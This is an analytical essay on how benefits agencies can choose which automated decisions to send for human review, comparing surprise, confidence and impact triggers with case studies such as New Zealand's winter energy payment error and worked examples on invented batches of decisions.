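| Errors left | 300 | 2,073 |

Reviewers who check 500 surprising decisions will find more than three times as many errors as usual, their highest monthly yield ever. But they will leave 2,073 errors in place, and the rule that produced them will produce another 2,000 in the next batch.

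The first 20 reviews would be more useful than the other 480. In a normal batch, about four of 20 surprising decisions would be wrong, probably for different reasons. With the faulty rule, about 13 would be wrong, and about 11 of those would share a cause. That would be enough evidence for a manager to switch off the rule, find everyone it affected and correct their cases together.

New Zealand's ministry got this kind of warning almost immediately. The winter payments began on 28 April, and on 30 April a staff member asked why some people weren't getting theirs. Staff, claimants and MPs' offices kept raising the question over the next three months. According to Waatea News, the ministry dealt with the queries one at a time and replied that the system was working as the law intended. Senior leaders didn't learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first query.

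People reported their surprise in time, and staff looked at it, but they checked only whether the software had followed the law, which it had. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an article that the site says AI wrote, quotes the review as calling the ministry's answer "technically correct". The review concluded that someone should have asked whether the law itself was doing what the government intended. An expectation-based trigger would have sent more cases to the same people, who would probably have given the same answer.

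A different fault three months earlier had been much easier to recognise. RNZ's *Hundreds of pensions affected by IT error* (2026) describes a man who phoned the ministry because his pension hadn't arrived. Staff told him that a system error had stopped the pensions of everyone who also received one from Canada or the Netherlands. The error affected about 200 people. Staff already knew about it and which group it had affected, perhaps because the software had plainly malfunctioned, whereas in April it was following the law.

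That fault also suggests that an office should count surprise separately for different groups. Another 200 surprised pensioners would barely change a national total, but they would stand out in a separate count of complaints from people with foreign pensions. An office could also count by type of payment, reason for the decision and date of the last software update. There would be some false alarms, because complaints will rise in a few groups by chance, but checking 20 cases costs only $400 at the invented price of $20 each.

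Stopping a system costs money if many of its decisions are right. Many of the Child Benefit claimants in HMRC's first rollout were ineligible, so HMRC would have overpaid them if it had never stopped their payments. The winter payment was an easier case, because the government had never wanted the annual checks to stop it for any pensioner. The ministry could have switched off that part of the process in May without losing any intended savings.

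Correcting all the errors at once also helps people who never complain. The ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, told affected pensioners in its *Winter Energy Payment update* that they didn't need to do anything. If the ministry had waited for each of the 16,270 to ask for a review, some would probably never have got their money.

The office also needs someone with authority to act on the alarm. New Zealand's review recommended monitoring complaints and system faults more closely after a new process starts, changing the law, and having workload forecasts checked independently. After Robodebt, a Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider setting up a body to monitor automated decisions. *Automated decision-making*, an article by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, reports that the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations in full or in principle.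 Such a body could help only if it heard about the complaints and could question a rule as well as the software that applied it.

### Surprising but lawful

A lawful change can also surprise many people at once. Until March 2026, people in New Zealand could have up to two boarders without affecting their housing subsidies. The new rule counts what every boarder pays. A woman who has had the same boarder for ten years may lose part of her subsidy, although nothing in her life has changed. A comparison with her last award would flag this as a sharp drop with no reported change, just as it would have flagged the cut to Tammy Dobbs's home-care hours.

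The ministry estimated that checking about 225,000 more people would save NZ$238 million over five years, or about NZ$212 a year per person. The amount would vary, but if the estimate was right, many people would lose money lawfully. Many of them would be surprised if they had not heard about the new rule.

An office could allow for the new rule in its predictions by working out how much each subsidy should fall because of boarders, then flag only the drops that the rule doesn't explain. This would remove many correct decisions from the list but also hide mistakes in the rule. If the office had allowed for the winter payment rule in the same way, the software would have treated all those stopped payments as explained.

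A few of the apparently explained cases are therefore worth keeping on the list. A reviewer can ask whether the law permits the decision, whether the government intended it, and whether anyone told the affected people. Someone whose allowance has expired may need only a clearer letter, but the pensioners needed somebody to notice that a lawful decision was still a mistake.

Some unlawful decisions surprise nobody. Australia changed the law in 2022 to give staff more discretion over whether to cut off job seekers who hadn't met their obligations. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the software, which wrongly stopped payments for more than two years. A job seeker who had missed several appointments and knew the old rules might well have expected to lose her payment, even though under the new law a person should have considered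 her case first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* investigated the failure by comparing the system with the law, which doesn't depend on anyone being surprised.

### How agencies choose cases now

Benefits agencies already use software to choose cases for staff to review, but mostly to find overpayments. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

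In this kind of review, staff check whether the claimant has given the department wrong information, rather than whether the department has made a wrong decision about her, as in the reviews considered so far. Being selected can therefore be a burden. Stevens's *Risky business* describes people who lost their payments for months after the department flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP had heard from 29 constituents whose payments the department had suspended indefinitely, with little explanation. According to Big Issue, the department has stopped suspending flagged claims automatically, and a charity has urged it to make the change permanent.

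US states have a strong financial reason to look for mistakes in food assistance. Overpayments and underpayments together came to about 10.6% of benefits in the 2025 financial year. Under a new federal law, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full.

Blake describes how several states use AI. Michigan's system looks for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. In three months it checked 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in possible payment errors, or about $8.60 per case. Having staff do the same checks would have cost $350,000 at the invented price of $20 a review, so the software makes sense only if its own checks are cheap. Nevada's system gives possible errors a risk score, and staff start with the highest. Its supplier says it helped staff find $130,000 a month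 in overpayments during its first two months.

These systems could also help claimants, since an early check may prevent a debt later. But the main federal error rate leaves out people a state wrongly refused, who are counted separately. A state could improve its rate while eligible families went without food assistance. If staff chose cases to review by how much money the state might lose, they would have little reason to look at the woman's stopped payment, because that mistake saved the state money.

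Michigan hasn't disclosed how often its system flags a case by mistake. It could find out by having staff re-decide a random sample of the flagged cases. It could also ask those families whether they recognised the information that the software had questioned, and ask the same of families whose applications it had refused.

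## Who stays silent, and who might feign surprise

Asking people whether they recognise the information behind a decision catches errors only if the people affected notice something odd and say so. Someone the office has wrongly refused three times expects a fourth refusal and isn't surprised by it. This is a serious objection to using surprise to trigger a review, because the people who expect least from an office may be the ones it has treated worst. Other people will be surprised but never reply, or will quietly keep money they didn't expect. Some will feign surprise to get a second chance.

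### Injuries that nobody notices

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path from an injury to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A person has to notice that she has been harmed, hold someone responsible, and ask them to put it right. For example, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. They began to claim compensation only after they came to see it as a problem.

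Most potential disputes end early on this path. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do see it that way. A claimant who assumes she filled in the form badly may accept a wrong refusal without contacting the office.

With an expectation-based trigger, someone can tell the office "I didn't expect this" without knowing whose fault it is or asking for a remedy. But she still has to notice that the outcome is odd, and Felstiner and colleagues think this step, which they call naming, may be the critical one. They suspect that reforms to make courts more accessible mainly help people who have already recognised their injury, and so increase inequality. A quick way to report surprise could have the same effect.

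Expectations also vary with social position. Felstiner and colleagues mention research in which better-off consumers were less satisfied with what they bought, and suggest that these consumers expected more rather than got worse goods. *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a study by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, reports a similar pattern in interviews with 37 people who had applied for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. Those who had thought themselves ineligible generally didn't challenge the decision, while those who had been confident but got nothing were more likely to. One applicant who challenged the decision said, "I honestly thought I would get it." The researchers didn't find out how the challenges ended, so the interviews can't show whether the confident applicants were right more often.

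Suppose the invented batch of 10,000 decisions covers two groups of 5,000 people. One group is used to fair treatment, and the other has learned to expect refusals. The office makes 200 mistakes in each group. Its mistakes surprise 60% of the confident group and 20% of the resigned group, and its right decisions surprise 10% of both:

| | Confident group | Resigned group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 200 |
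| Surprising and wrong | 120 | 40 |
| Surprising and right | 480 | 480 |
| Decisions reviewed, out of 500 | 268 | 232 |
| Errors found | 54 | 18 |

The office finds three times as many errors in the confident group, although it treated both groups equally badly. A manager who checked only how many reviews each group received would see little wrong. Checking the share of reviews that find an error might lead the manager to make things worse. That share is 20% in the confident group and about 8% in the resigned group, so moving all 500 reviews to the confident group would raise the total from about 70 errors found to 100, but leave the resigned group with no reviews. A better overall result can hide a worse one for some people, as with the gaps between groups under confidence-based review.

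One remedy is to tell people what to expect. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages for a strip search during a traffic stop, hundreds of others called the station with similar stories. A benefits office could send each applicant an estimate of her award, based on her answers, when she applies. Someone who had expected nothing would then have a figure to compare with the decision.

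### What a reasonable person would expect

Courts usually judge a driver accused of negligence by what a reasonable driver would have done, whatever this driver was thinking. An office could judge surprise the same way, by what a reasonable person with the claimant's record would have expected rather than what she herself expected. This would protect resigned and confident claimants equally.

The difficulty is deciding what this reasonable person knows. After three refusals, it is reasonable to predict a fourth, so a standard based on past decisions would not send the man's case to a human reviewer. The office would have to ask what someone in his position would expect from an office that follows its own rules. But that expectation is a belief about what he is entitled to, which the strict definition of surprise leaves out. And if the office could always work out what its rules entitle him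 to, it would not have refused him.

The standard can still serve as a second, simpler check that relies on different information. For instance, the office could apply a rough version of the rules to what the man wrote on his form, leaving out the payroll file and other outside records, and flag the refusal if the two results disagree. This check wouldn't have to be very accurate. If it flagged 40% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones in both groups, 500 reviews would find about 70 errors, as many as reported surprise does in the table, but they would be split evenly, with about 36 in each group.

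The drawback is that the office no longer learns anything from the claimant beyond what she wrote on the form. If she left out a fact because nobody asked about it, the reasonable person won't know it either. The check also takes the answers as true, so it would flag anyone who lied on the form.

### Refusals that nobody appeals

Even people who know that a decision is wrong often let it stand. The best figures come from appeals, which take more effort than replying to a text message. Humans rather than software make many of the decisions counted, but the figures still show how rarely people challenge a refusal.

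Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for Americans who are over 65 or disabled, and they require approval in advance for many kinds of care. Marketplace plans are for people who buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Two reports by the health research organisation KFF give figures for 2024, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026):

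| Type of refusal | Number | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for future care | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Marketplace, bills for care already given | 85 million | At least 0.3% | About 34% |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed and 43% of the marketplace ones. These newer figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests for future care. That narrower scope may explain the fall from 80.7% to 67%, so the fall doesn't show that insurers became stricter.

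The 80.7% is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, not the share of all refusals that were wrong. Out of 1,000 refusals at the 2024 rates, patients or their doctors appeal 115, and the insurer reverses 93. Nobody has looked again at the other 885. If all 885 were right, about 9% of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, and if all 885 were wrong, about 98% were. Even the 93 reversals may include refusals that were right at the time, because a doctor can add missing paperwork on appeal.

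To narrow that range, somebody has to check refusals that nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, a US government watchdog, examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of such refusals should have been approvals under Medicare's coverage rules. Yet when people appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016, insurers reversed about 75% of them. The periods differ, and the older figure includes refusals to pay for care already given, but a gap this large suggests that people tend to appeal the refusals most likely to be wrong.

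In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that somebody had appealed, which is encouraging for any trigger that relies on people's objections. But only 3% of all refusals were both wrong and reversed within three months, leaving about ten of every 13 wrong refusals in place.

Reversal rates also depend on the type of care and on who decides the appeal. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), but patients and their doctors had appealed only 18% of all such refusals. For inpatient rehabilitation, insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals that month. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives a range from 14% at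 one insurer to 86% at another. If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which may encourage the plan to reverse its own refusal first. Marketplace plans don't send rejected appeals to an outside reviewer automatically.

The UK's figures for PIP show the same gap between the share of appeals that succeed and the share of all decisions that are overturned. A claimant must first ask DWP to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. In the five years to April 2026, 28% of completed reconsiderations changed the award, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). For first decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025, 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, and in 19% of those appeals DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. Tribunals overturned only 3%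 of all those first decisions. But Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that claimants won 64% of PIP appeals in one quarter. Neither the 3% nor the 64% is the share of decisions that were wrong.

Some people stay silent because of administrative burden (the time, effort and stress of dealing with an institution). One person DWP interviewed had waited an hour and 45 minutes on the phone, and another had gone into work while ill to print the form. Some were too exhausted to continue or thought nothing would change. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said one person who didn't challenge the decision. Others don't know they can object. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of insured Americans were unsure whether they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019)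 cites a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of posts, in which 245 had chosen not to appeal. Some of them hadn't expected an answer.

### Asking everyone

A defender of the trigger can reply that an office can ask everyone the same short question instead of waiting for appeals. Reporting surprise then takes one word rather than a form, a printer and a long phone call. Lyons and colleagues point out that it is already good practice in Australian administrative law to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let her respond first. An office could extend this practice to favourable decisions.

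Asking people whether a decision surprised them may change how they see it. Felstiner and colleagues observe that a researcher who asks workers about symptoms may alter how they see their own health. Similarly, a claimant who had barely read her letter may decide, once the office asks, that the result is odd. If the decision is wrong, this is useful because the question helps her name the problem. But an office that starts asking will also hear more surprise at correct decisions, so it can't assume that reviewing these cases will uncover errors as often as reviewing spontaneous complaints did.

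Asking everyone doesn't help a person who truthfully answers that she expected the refusal. Nor does it reach people who never answer.

The office can correct a count by giving extra weight to replies from groups that rarely respond. If one group replies a third as often as another, the office can count each reply from that group three times when it looks for signs of a faulty rule. This works only if the people who reply are similar to the people in their group who don't. Weighting also can't show a reviewer which of the silent people need help.

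For individual cases, extra weight means a larger share of the reviews. In the example with two groups, giving each group 250 reviews barely changes the result. The office would find 50 errors in the confident group and 19 in the resigned group. To find equal numbers, it would have to give the resigned group 361 reviews and the confident group 139. It would then find about 28 errors in each group, or 56 in total, about 16 fewer than without the weighting. An office might accept finding fewer errors for the sake of fairness. But however it divides the reviews of surprising decisions, it will miss the 160 mistakes that the resigned group expected, which it can find only with a different trigger or a random audit.

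### Errors in the person's favour

Patients have no reason to appeal an approval, so the reversal rates leave out mistaken approvals. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, according to KFF. If 1% of those approvals were mistakes, about 487,000 requests were wrongly approved, which is more than the total number of refusals appealed. The PIP tribunal figure is also one-sided, because it counts only decisions that changed in the claimant's favour.

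Felstiner and colleagues call an experience injurious only if the person dislikes it, so an overpayment doesn't become an injury until the office asks for the money back. The claimant who receives $612 a month instead of $580 would owe $768 after two years. Her surprise at the bill would be real, but it would come 23 months after it could first have helped the office catch the error.

People who do notice an overpayment have reasons to keep quiet. They may need the money, hope the rules have changed, or fear that the office will accuse them of fraud. A cardholder loses money by ignoring a payment she didn't make, whereas a claimant who ignores an unexplained $400 gains, at least for a while. If the office treats the claimant's silence as agreement, it will record the overpayment as a correct decision, much as a bank labels an undisputed payment genuine.

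Predicted surprise works better for sudden overpayments, because a model can flag a sharp rise as easily as a sharp fall, whether or not the claimant says anything. To encourage reports, an office could also promise that anyone who questions an increase within a month may keep what she has already received. For the woman with the extra $32 a month, this would cost the office $32 and save her from a debt of $768. Neither method finds awards that have been too high from the start, though random audits would find some.

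### When surprise earns a reviewer

If saying "I didn't expect this" brings a human reviewer, people who expected the decision have a reason to say it too. Lyons, Miller and Velloso argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023) that people prefer human reviewers partly because humans seem easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued contact with a reviewer as a chance to influence her and to make sure she understood them.

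*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work with a similar explanation. In the paper's own experiment, 223 people read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They rated the decision-maker as more able and better intentioned when a person worked with software than when the software decided alone. So people may want a reviewer because they think she will do a better job, and those who want to influence her don't necessarily plan to lie. Neither study measured how often people would feign surprise. But some people DWP interviewed had asked for a reconsideration mainly to complain about how DWP had treated them, which suggests that people will use a route to a human for purposes its designers didn't intend.

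The incentive to feign surprise could be strong. Suppose reviewers mistakenly restore 5% of the payments the office was right to stop, and a restored payment is worth $1,000. A review is then worth $50 on average to someone who knows she isn't eligible, and asking for it takes a minute.

In the original batch, reviewers find 100 errors by checking 500 surprising decisions. If enough people feign surprise to double the number of right decisions reported as surprising, reviewers will find only about 56 errors in 500 reviews. But some of the people who pretend will have been wronged. The man with three refusals could get his case reviewed by claiming a surprise he doesn't feel. If half of the 160 people who expected the wrong decision they got did this as well, reviewers would find about 71 errors. Reporting surprise would then be close to filing an ordinary appeal.

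Recording people's forecasts before the decision would prevent feigned surprise only while they don't know what the forecasts are for. Once they know, the safest answer is always "I'm certain my payment will continue." Recording forecasts also doesn't help people who are resigned to a bad decision, because their low expectations become a reason not to review their cases.

Paying people for accurate forecasts is a standard way to encourage honesty. Suppose the office counts a continued payment as 1 and a stopped one as 0, and pays each person $1 minus the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome. A claimant who thinks she has a 20% chance of keeping her payment earns 84 cents on average if she says so and 20 cents if she says 100%, so lying costs her 64 cents. But if the lie guarantees a review whenever her payment stops, it is worth $40 to her, an 80% chance of a $50 benefit.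 To make honesty the better choice for her, the office would have to raise the $1 to about $63, more than three times the cost of a review, and offer it to all 10,000 people.

A reasonable-person standard avoids the problem of feigned surprise, because a claim of surprise has no effect on it. Letting reviewers lower an award as well as raise it would also deter it, but would frighten honest people too, probably the resigned ones most.

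Asking about facts is more promising than asking about surprise. Nobody can prove that a claimant expected her payment to stop, but if she falsely denies working for a company, one call to the employer can expose the lie. Factual questions also help the man with three refusals. If the office refused him because its records show a partner living at his address, he can truthfully reply that he lives alone, even though he expected the refusal.

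## Comparing and combining the three triggers under one budget

An office with 500 reviews can give them all to one trigger or combine several. To compare these choices fairly, every rule has to face the same batch under the same assumptions:

- The office makes 10,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong. It wrongly stops 100 payments, which costs each person $1,000, and makes 300 smaller errors that cost $100 each.
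- A review costs $20, and reviewers recognise every error they see.
- The software's 1,000 least confident decisions include 150 errors.
- Of the wrong decisions, 60% surprise the affected person. Of the right ones, 10% do. The office finds out in time to act.
- The office stops 1,000 payments in all, including the 100 wrong ones.
- Low confidence and surprise are as common among costly errors as among small ones, and as common among correct stops as among other right decisions.
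- Among wrong decisions, people are surprised equally often whether the software was sure or unsure. The same holds among right decisions.
- If a rule flags more decisions than reviewers can check, the office picks from them at random.

| How the office chooses 500 decisions | Errors found | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | $6,500 |
| Confidence | 75 | $24,375 |
| Surprise | 100 | $32,500 |
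| Impact | 50 | $50,000 |
| Surprise and confidence | 138 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and impact | 65 | $64,600 |
| Surprise and impact | 76 | $76,500 |
| All three | 146 | $85,600 |

Of the three triggers used alone, surprise finds the most errors and impact finds the fewest. But every error the impact trigger finds is a wrongly stopped payment, so it prevents about twice as much harm as the confidence trigger.

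Picking at random from the 1,000 least confident decisions slightly understates how well the confidence trigger works, because a real confidence score would also rank the decisions within that group. If the 500 least confident decisions contained 100 of the 150 errors, the confidence trigger would catch as many errors as the surprise trigger.

Surprise and confidence work well together because few right decisions set off both triggers:

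| Group | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising, low confidence | 175 | 90 | 51% |
| Surprising, high confidence | 1,025 | 150 | 15% |
| Expected, low confidence | 825 | 60 | 7% |
| Expected, high confidence | 7,975 | 100 | 1% |

The office reviews all 175 decisions in the first group and finds 90 errors. It spends the other 325 reviews on the second group and finds about 48 more.

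Combining surprise with impact means first reviewing the 150 stopped payments that surprised someone, 60 of which are wrong. The remaining 350 reviews go to other stopped payments and find about 16 errors. Using all three signals means ranking decisions by expected harm. This finds more errors than using surprise and confidence alone, because 10% of the stopped payments in this batch are wrong, compared with about 3% of the other decisions.

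Singh and colleagues calculate a break-even price for human review, which is roughly the harm averted per review. It is $49 for confidence, $65 for surprise, $100 for impact and $171 for all three combined. With surprise and impact combined, the first 150 reviews avert an average of $400 of harm each, and the other 350 avert $47 each. Even $47 is more than a review costs, so the office should want a bigger budget. With all three signals, it would be worth reviewing every stopped payment and about 145 other decisions.

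### If many right decisions surprise people

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that only 10% of correct decisions surprise the person affected. If 40% do, 4,080 people are surprised, and reviewing 500 of them finds only 29 errors. The surprise trigger finds fewer errors than the confidence trigger once more than about 14% of correct decisions are surprising, and at 60% it is no better than choosing at random.

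For the surprise trigger to find as many errors as the confidence trigger, surprise has to be at least 4.2 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. The hiring experiment suggested that it was only about twice as common, occurring in 68% of wrong decisions and 34% of right ones. On that evidence, an office that had to pick a single trigger shouldn't pick surprise.

The combinations hold up much better:

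| Rule | 60% of wrong and 10% of right decisions surprise | 60% and 40% | 68% and 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, errors found | 100 | 29 | 38 |
| Surprise and confidence, errors found | 138 | 97 | 111 |
| Surprise and impact, harm averted | $76,500 | $65,500 | $74,400 |
| All three, harm averted | $85,600 | $75,800 | $82,200 |

A weak surprise signal is good enough when the office combines it with impact, because the office then needs it only to help choose among 1,000 stopped payments, half of which reviewers could check anyway. With surprise alone, the office would have to use it to pick 500 decisions from 10,000.

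The fairest way to test surprise is therefore to measure what it adds to confidence and impact, which avert $64,600 without it. In the middle column of the table, where 40% of correct decisions surprise people, it adds about $11,200. All the reviews in that case go to stopped payments, so the office could spend up to about $11 on asking each of the 1,000 people whose payments were stopped and still gain overall.

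### Signals that overlap

These results also assume that the software's low confidence and people's surprise are separate evidence. Suppose instead that half of the surprising decisions are also low-confidence, among both the right and the wrong ones. The group that sets off both triggers then grows from 175 to 600, but only 20% of it is wrong, the same share as among all surprising decisions. Low confidence then doesn't help pick out the errors among surprising decisions, and the office finds 100 errors instead of 138.

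An office has to use data to decide which flagged cases to review first, because when triggers overlap more, starting with cases flagged twice can work worse than using a single trigger. If all 1,000 low-confidence decisions surprised people, an office that started with cases flagged twice would find 75 errors. It would do much better to start with the 200 surprising decisions the software was confident about, because 90 of those would be wrong.

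AI models' errors overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and their errors were so similar that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows mathematically that if judges' errors stay positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence adding more judges can provide. A claimant's errors should overlap less with the software's, since she knows things that are not in the file. But *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that a leading method for combining a person's prediction with a model's by Bayes' rule assumes the two are independent, and an office would have to test whether that holds for its claimants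 and software.

Bayes' rule also goes wrong if the starting odds are wrong. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used language models to score each paragraph of European Court of Human Rights cases, then combined the scores to predict whether the court had found a violation. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.16 to 0.46. The formula assumed that the court finds a violation in 90% of cases, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases involved one. The benefits office could make a similar mistake with a surprising stopped payment. It would put the chance of error at 20% if it started from the 4% error rate for all decisions, instead of the correct 40%, which comes from starting with the 10% rate for stopped payments.

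Saka's combined system never predicted outcomes better than a language model used directly, but tuning made it better at choosing cases for review. After tuning, it sent people 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong, up from 72.1%. However, it decided only about 16% of cases without a person, down from roughly 27%.

### Learning from past reviews

An office can learn how the signals relate by training a model on its old reviews. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, did this with accounting software that sorts transactions into categories for bookkeepers to confirm or correct. They trained a second model to predict, from the system's logs, whether a bookkeeper would confirm each category. When bookkeepers could review 20% of transactions, choosing them by the second model's predictions left 29.1% of the necessary corrections unreviewed, compared with 36.3% when choosing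 by the software's own confidence.

A benefits office could do the same and add claimants' answers to the data. Its task would be harder, because only 4% of the decisions in the invented batch are wrong, while bookkeepers corrected 29% of the predictions in that system. The office would also need to know which reviewers to learn from. Sinha and Pandey found a group of reviewers who worked fast and rarely changed their minds. Only 5.2% of their corrections survived without a colleague overturning them, compared with 99.2% for equally decisive experts. A model that learned from both groups without distinguishing them would learn the first group's mistakes.

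*PairAudit* (2026) describes a way to switch lists partway through. Reviewers first check a small sample, which counts towards the budget, and use the results to decide whether to replace part of the queue ranked by the software's uncertainty with cases from another ranking. This would protect an office from a very bad list, but it couldn't show which of two similar lists was better. If reviewers checked 40 surprising decisions and 40 low-confidence ones, they would expect eight errors in one sample and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

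A different approach is to ask what a human answer would change. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a score that predicts how a person would respond to a case and how much that response would improve the final decision. The score beat two learning-to-defer methods on average at every budget from 5% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to questions for claimants. If the law ends a payment on a child's 20th birthday and nobody disputes the date of birth, asking the parent whether she expected the payment to end will not help a reviewer.

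### Asking first, checking second

The office can save its reviewers' time by starting with checks that don't need a reviewer. In a staged design, it would text each person whose payment is about to stop and name the fact behind the decision, such as a job at a particular company. If she disputes that fact, software would check it against a source other than the one it came from. A human would review the remaining cases.

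Suppose that 80% of the 1,000 people reply. Of those whose payments the office is about to stop wrongly, 60% dispute the fact, and the others confirm it because the office has misapplied a rule. Of those whose payments should stop, 10% dispute it anyway:

| Response | People | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes the fact | 120 | 48 |
| Doesn't reply | 200 | 20 |
| Confirms the fact | 680 | 32 |

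If the automatic check clears up half of the 48 justified disputes, reviewers have 96 disputes left. They can check all of those, the cases of everyone who didn't reply, and 204 of the cases where the person confirmed the fact. Together the three stages catch about 78 wrongly stopped payments and avert $77,600 of harm. That is slightly more than the office would avert if it knew exactly whom each stopped payment surprised, though no office has that information.

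The automatic check adds only about one of those 78, but it lets 24 people get an answer without waiting for a reviewer. For the woman with the namesake, it might compare the national insurance number in the payroll file with hers. Comparing her name and date of birth again would only repeat the error. The check should settle disputes only in the claimant's favour. Otherwise it could reject an honest reply because of a second false record, and no human would see the case.

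Reviewing the 200 silent cases matters as much as sending the texts, because 20 of those payments are wrongly stopped.

The office shouldn't text all 10,000 people. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants wanted more chances to confirm what an agent was doing, but not at every step. One participant would rather have done the whole task alone than approve each step.

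Breast screening provides large-scale evidence for staged review. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software sorted mammograms by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomised 105,915 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the sorting alone may not explain the gain. Every woman still had at least one human reader, whereas an office that can review only 5% of its decisions has to leave the rest without human review.

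### The price of a random audit

None of these rules shows the office how many errors it has missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that this is unavoidable when reviewers open only flagged cases. Two batches can have identical flagged decisions even if every unflagged decision is right in one batch and wrong in the other. Reviewers would see the same thing in both, so they have to open some unflagged cases to put an upper limit on the number of missed errors.

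Suppose the office uses surprise and confidence as triggers and moves 50 of its 500 reviews to the 7,975 decisions that neither trigger flags. It misses about seven errors that those reviews would have found and probably finds one or none among the unflagged decisions, for a net loss of just under seven errors per batch.

One batch's audit would reveal very little. There is a 53% chance that all 50 decisions turn out to be right, even though the 7,975 contain 100 errors. When an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

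1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 cases this is 5.8%, or about 460 missed errors, which is more errors than the whole batch contains. To show that it had missed fewer than 100, the office would have to check about 235 unflagged decisions and find no errors.

So the office has to pool its audits across batches. After 20 batches, it would have checked 1,000 unflagged decisions and found perhaps 13 errors. It could then estimate that it had missed between about 55 and 180 errors per batch, provided the error rate had stayed steady. The audits would have used reviews that could otherwise have found about 130 errors. The office also needs to audit a few of the 825 low-confidence decisions that surprised nobody, because this rule never selects them for review.

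In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use random checks to set the trigger. Reviewers check every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. If they check one in 160 of the confident decisions, each error they find there counts as 160. The threshold rises when reviewers seem to be missing too many errors and falls when they are catching more than necessary. In tests on unsafe chatbot replies, interview transcripts and image labels, the share of errors missed generally stayed close to the target.

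The method works even with poor confidence scores, but better scores reduce the number of reviews, so an office could give it a score that combines all three triggers. However, the method fixes the share of errors that may escape and lets the number of reviews vary, so an office with a fixed budget of 500 reviews can't be sure of having enough to follow it. The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful when errors are rare. With one random check in 160, the part of the guarantee that depends on these checks allows the true share of missed errors to differ from the target by up to 40 percentage points after one batch, and by up to one point after 40 batches. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right.

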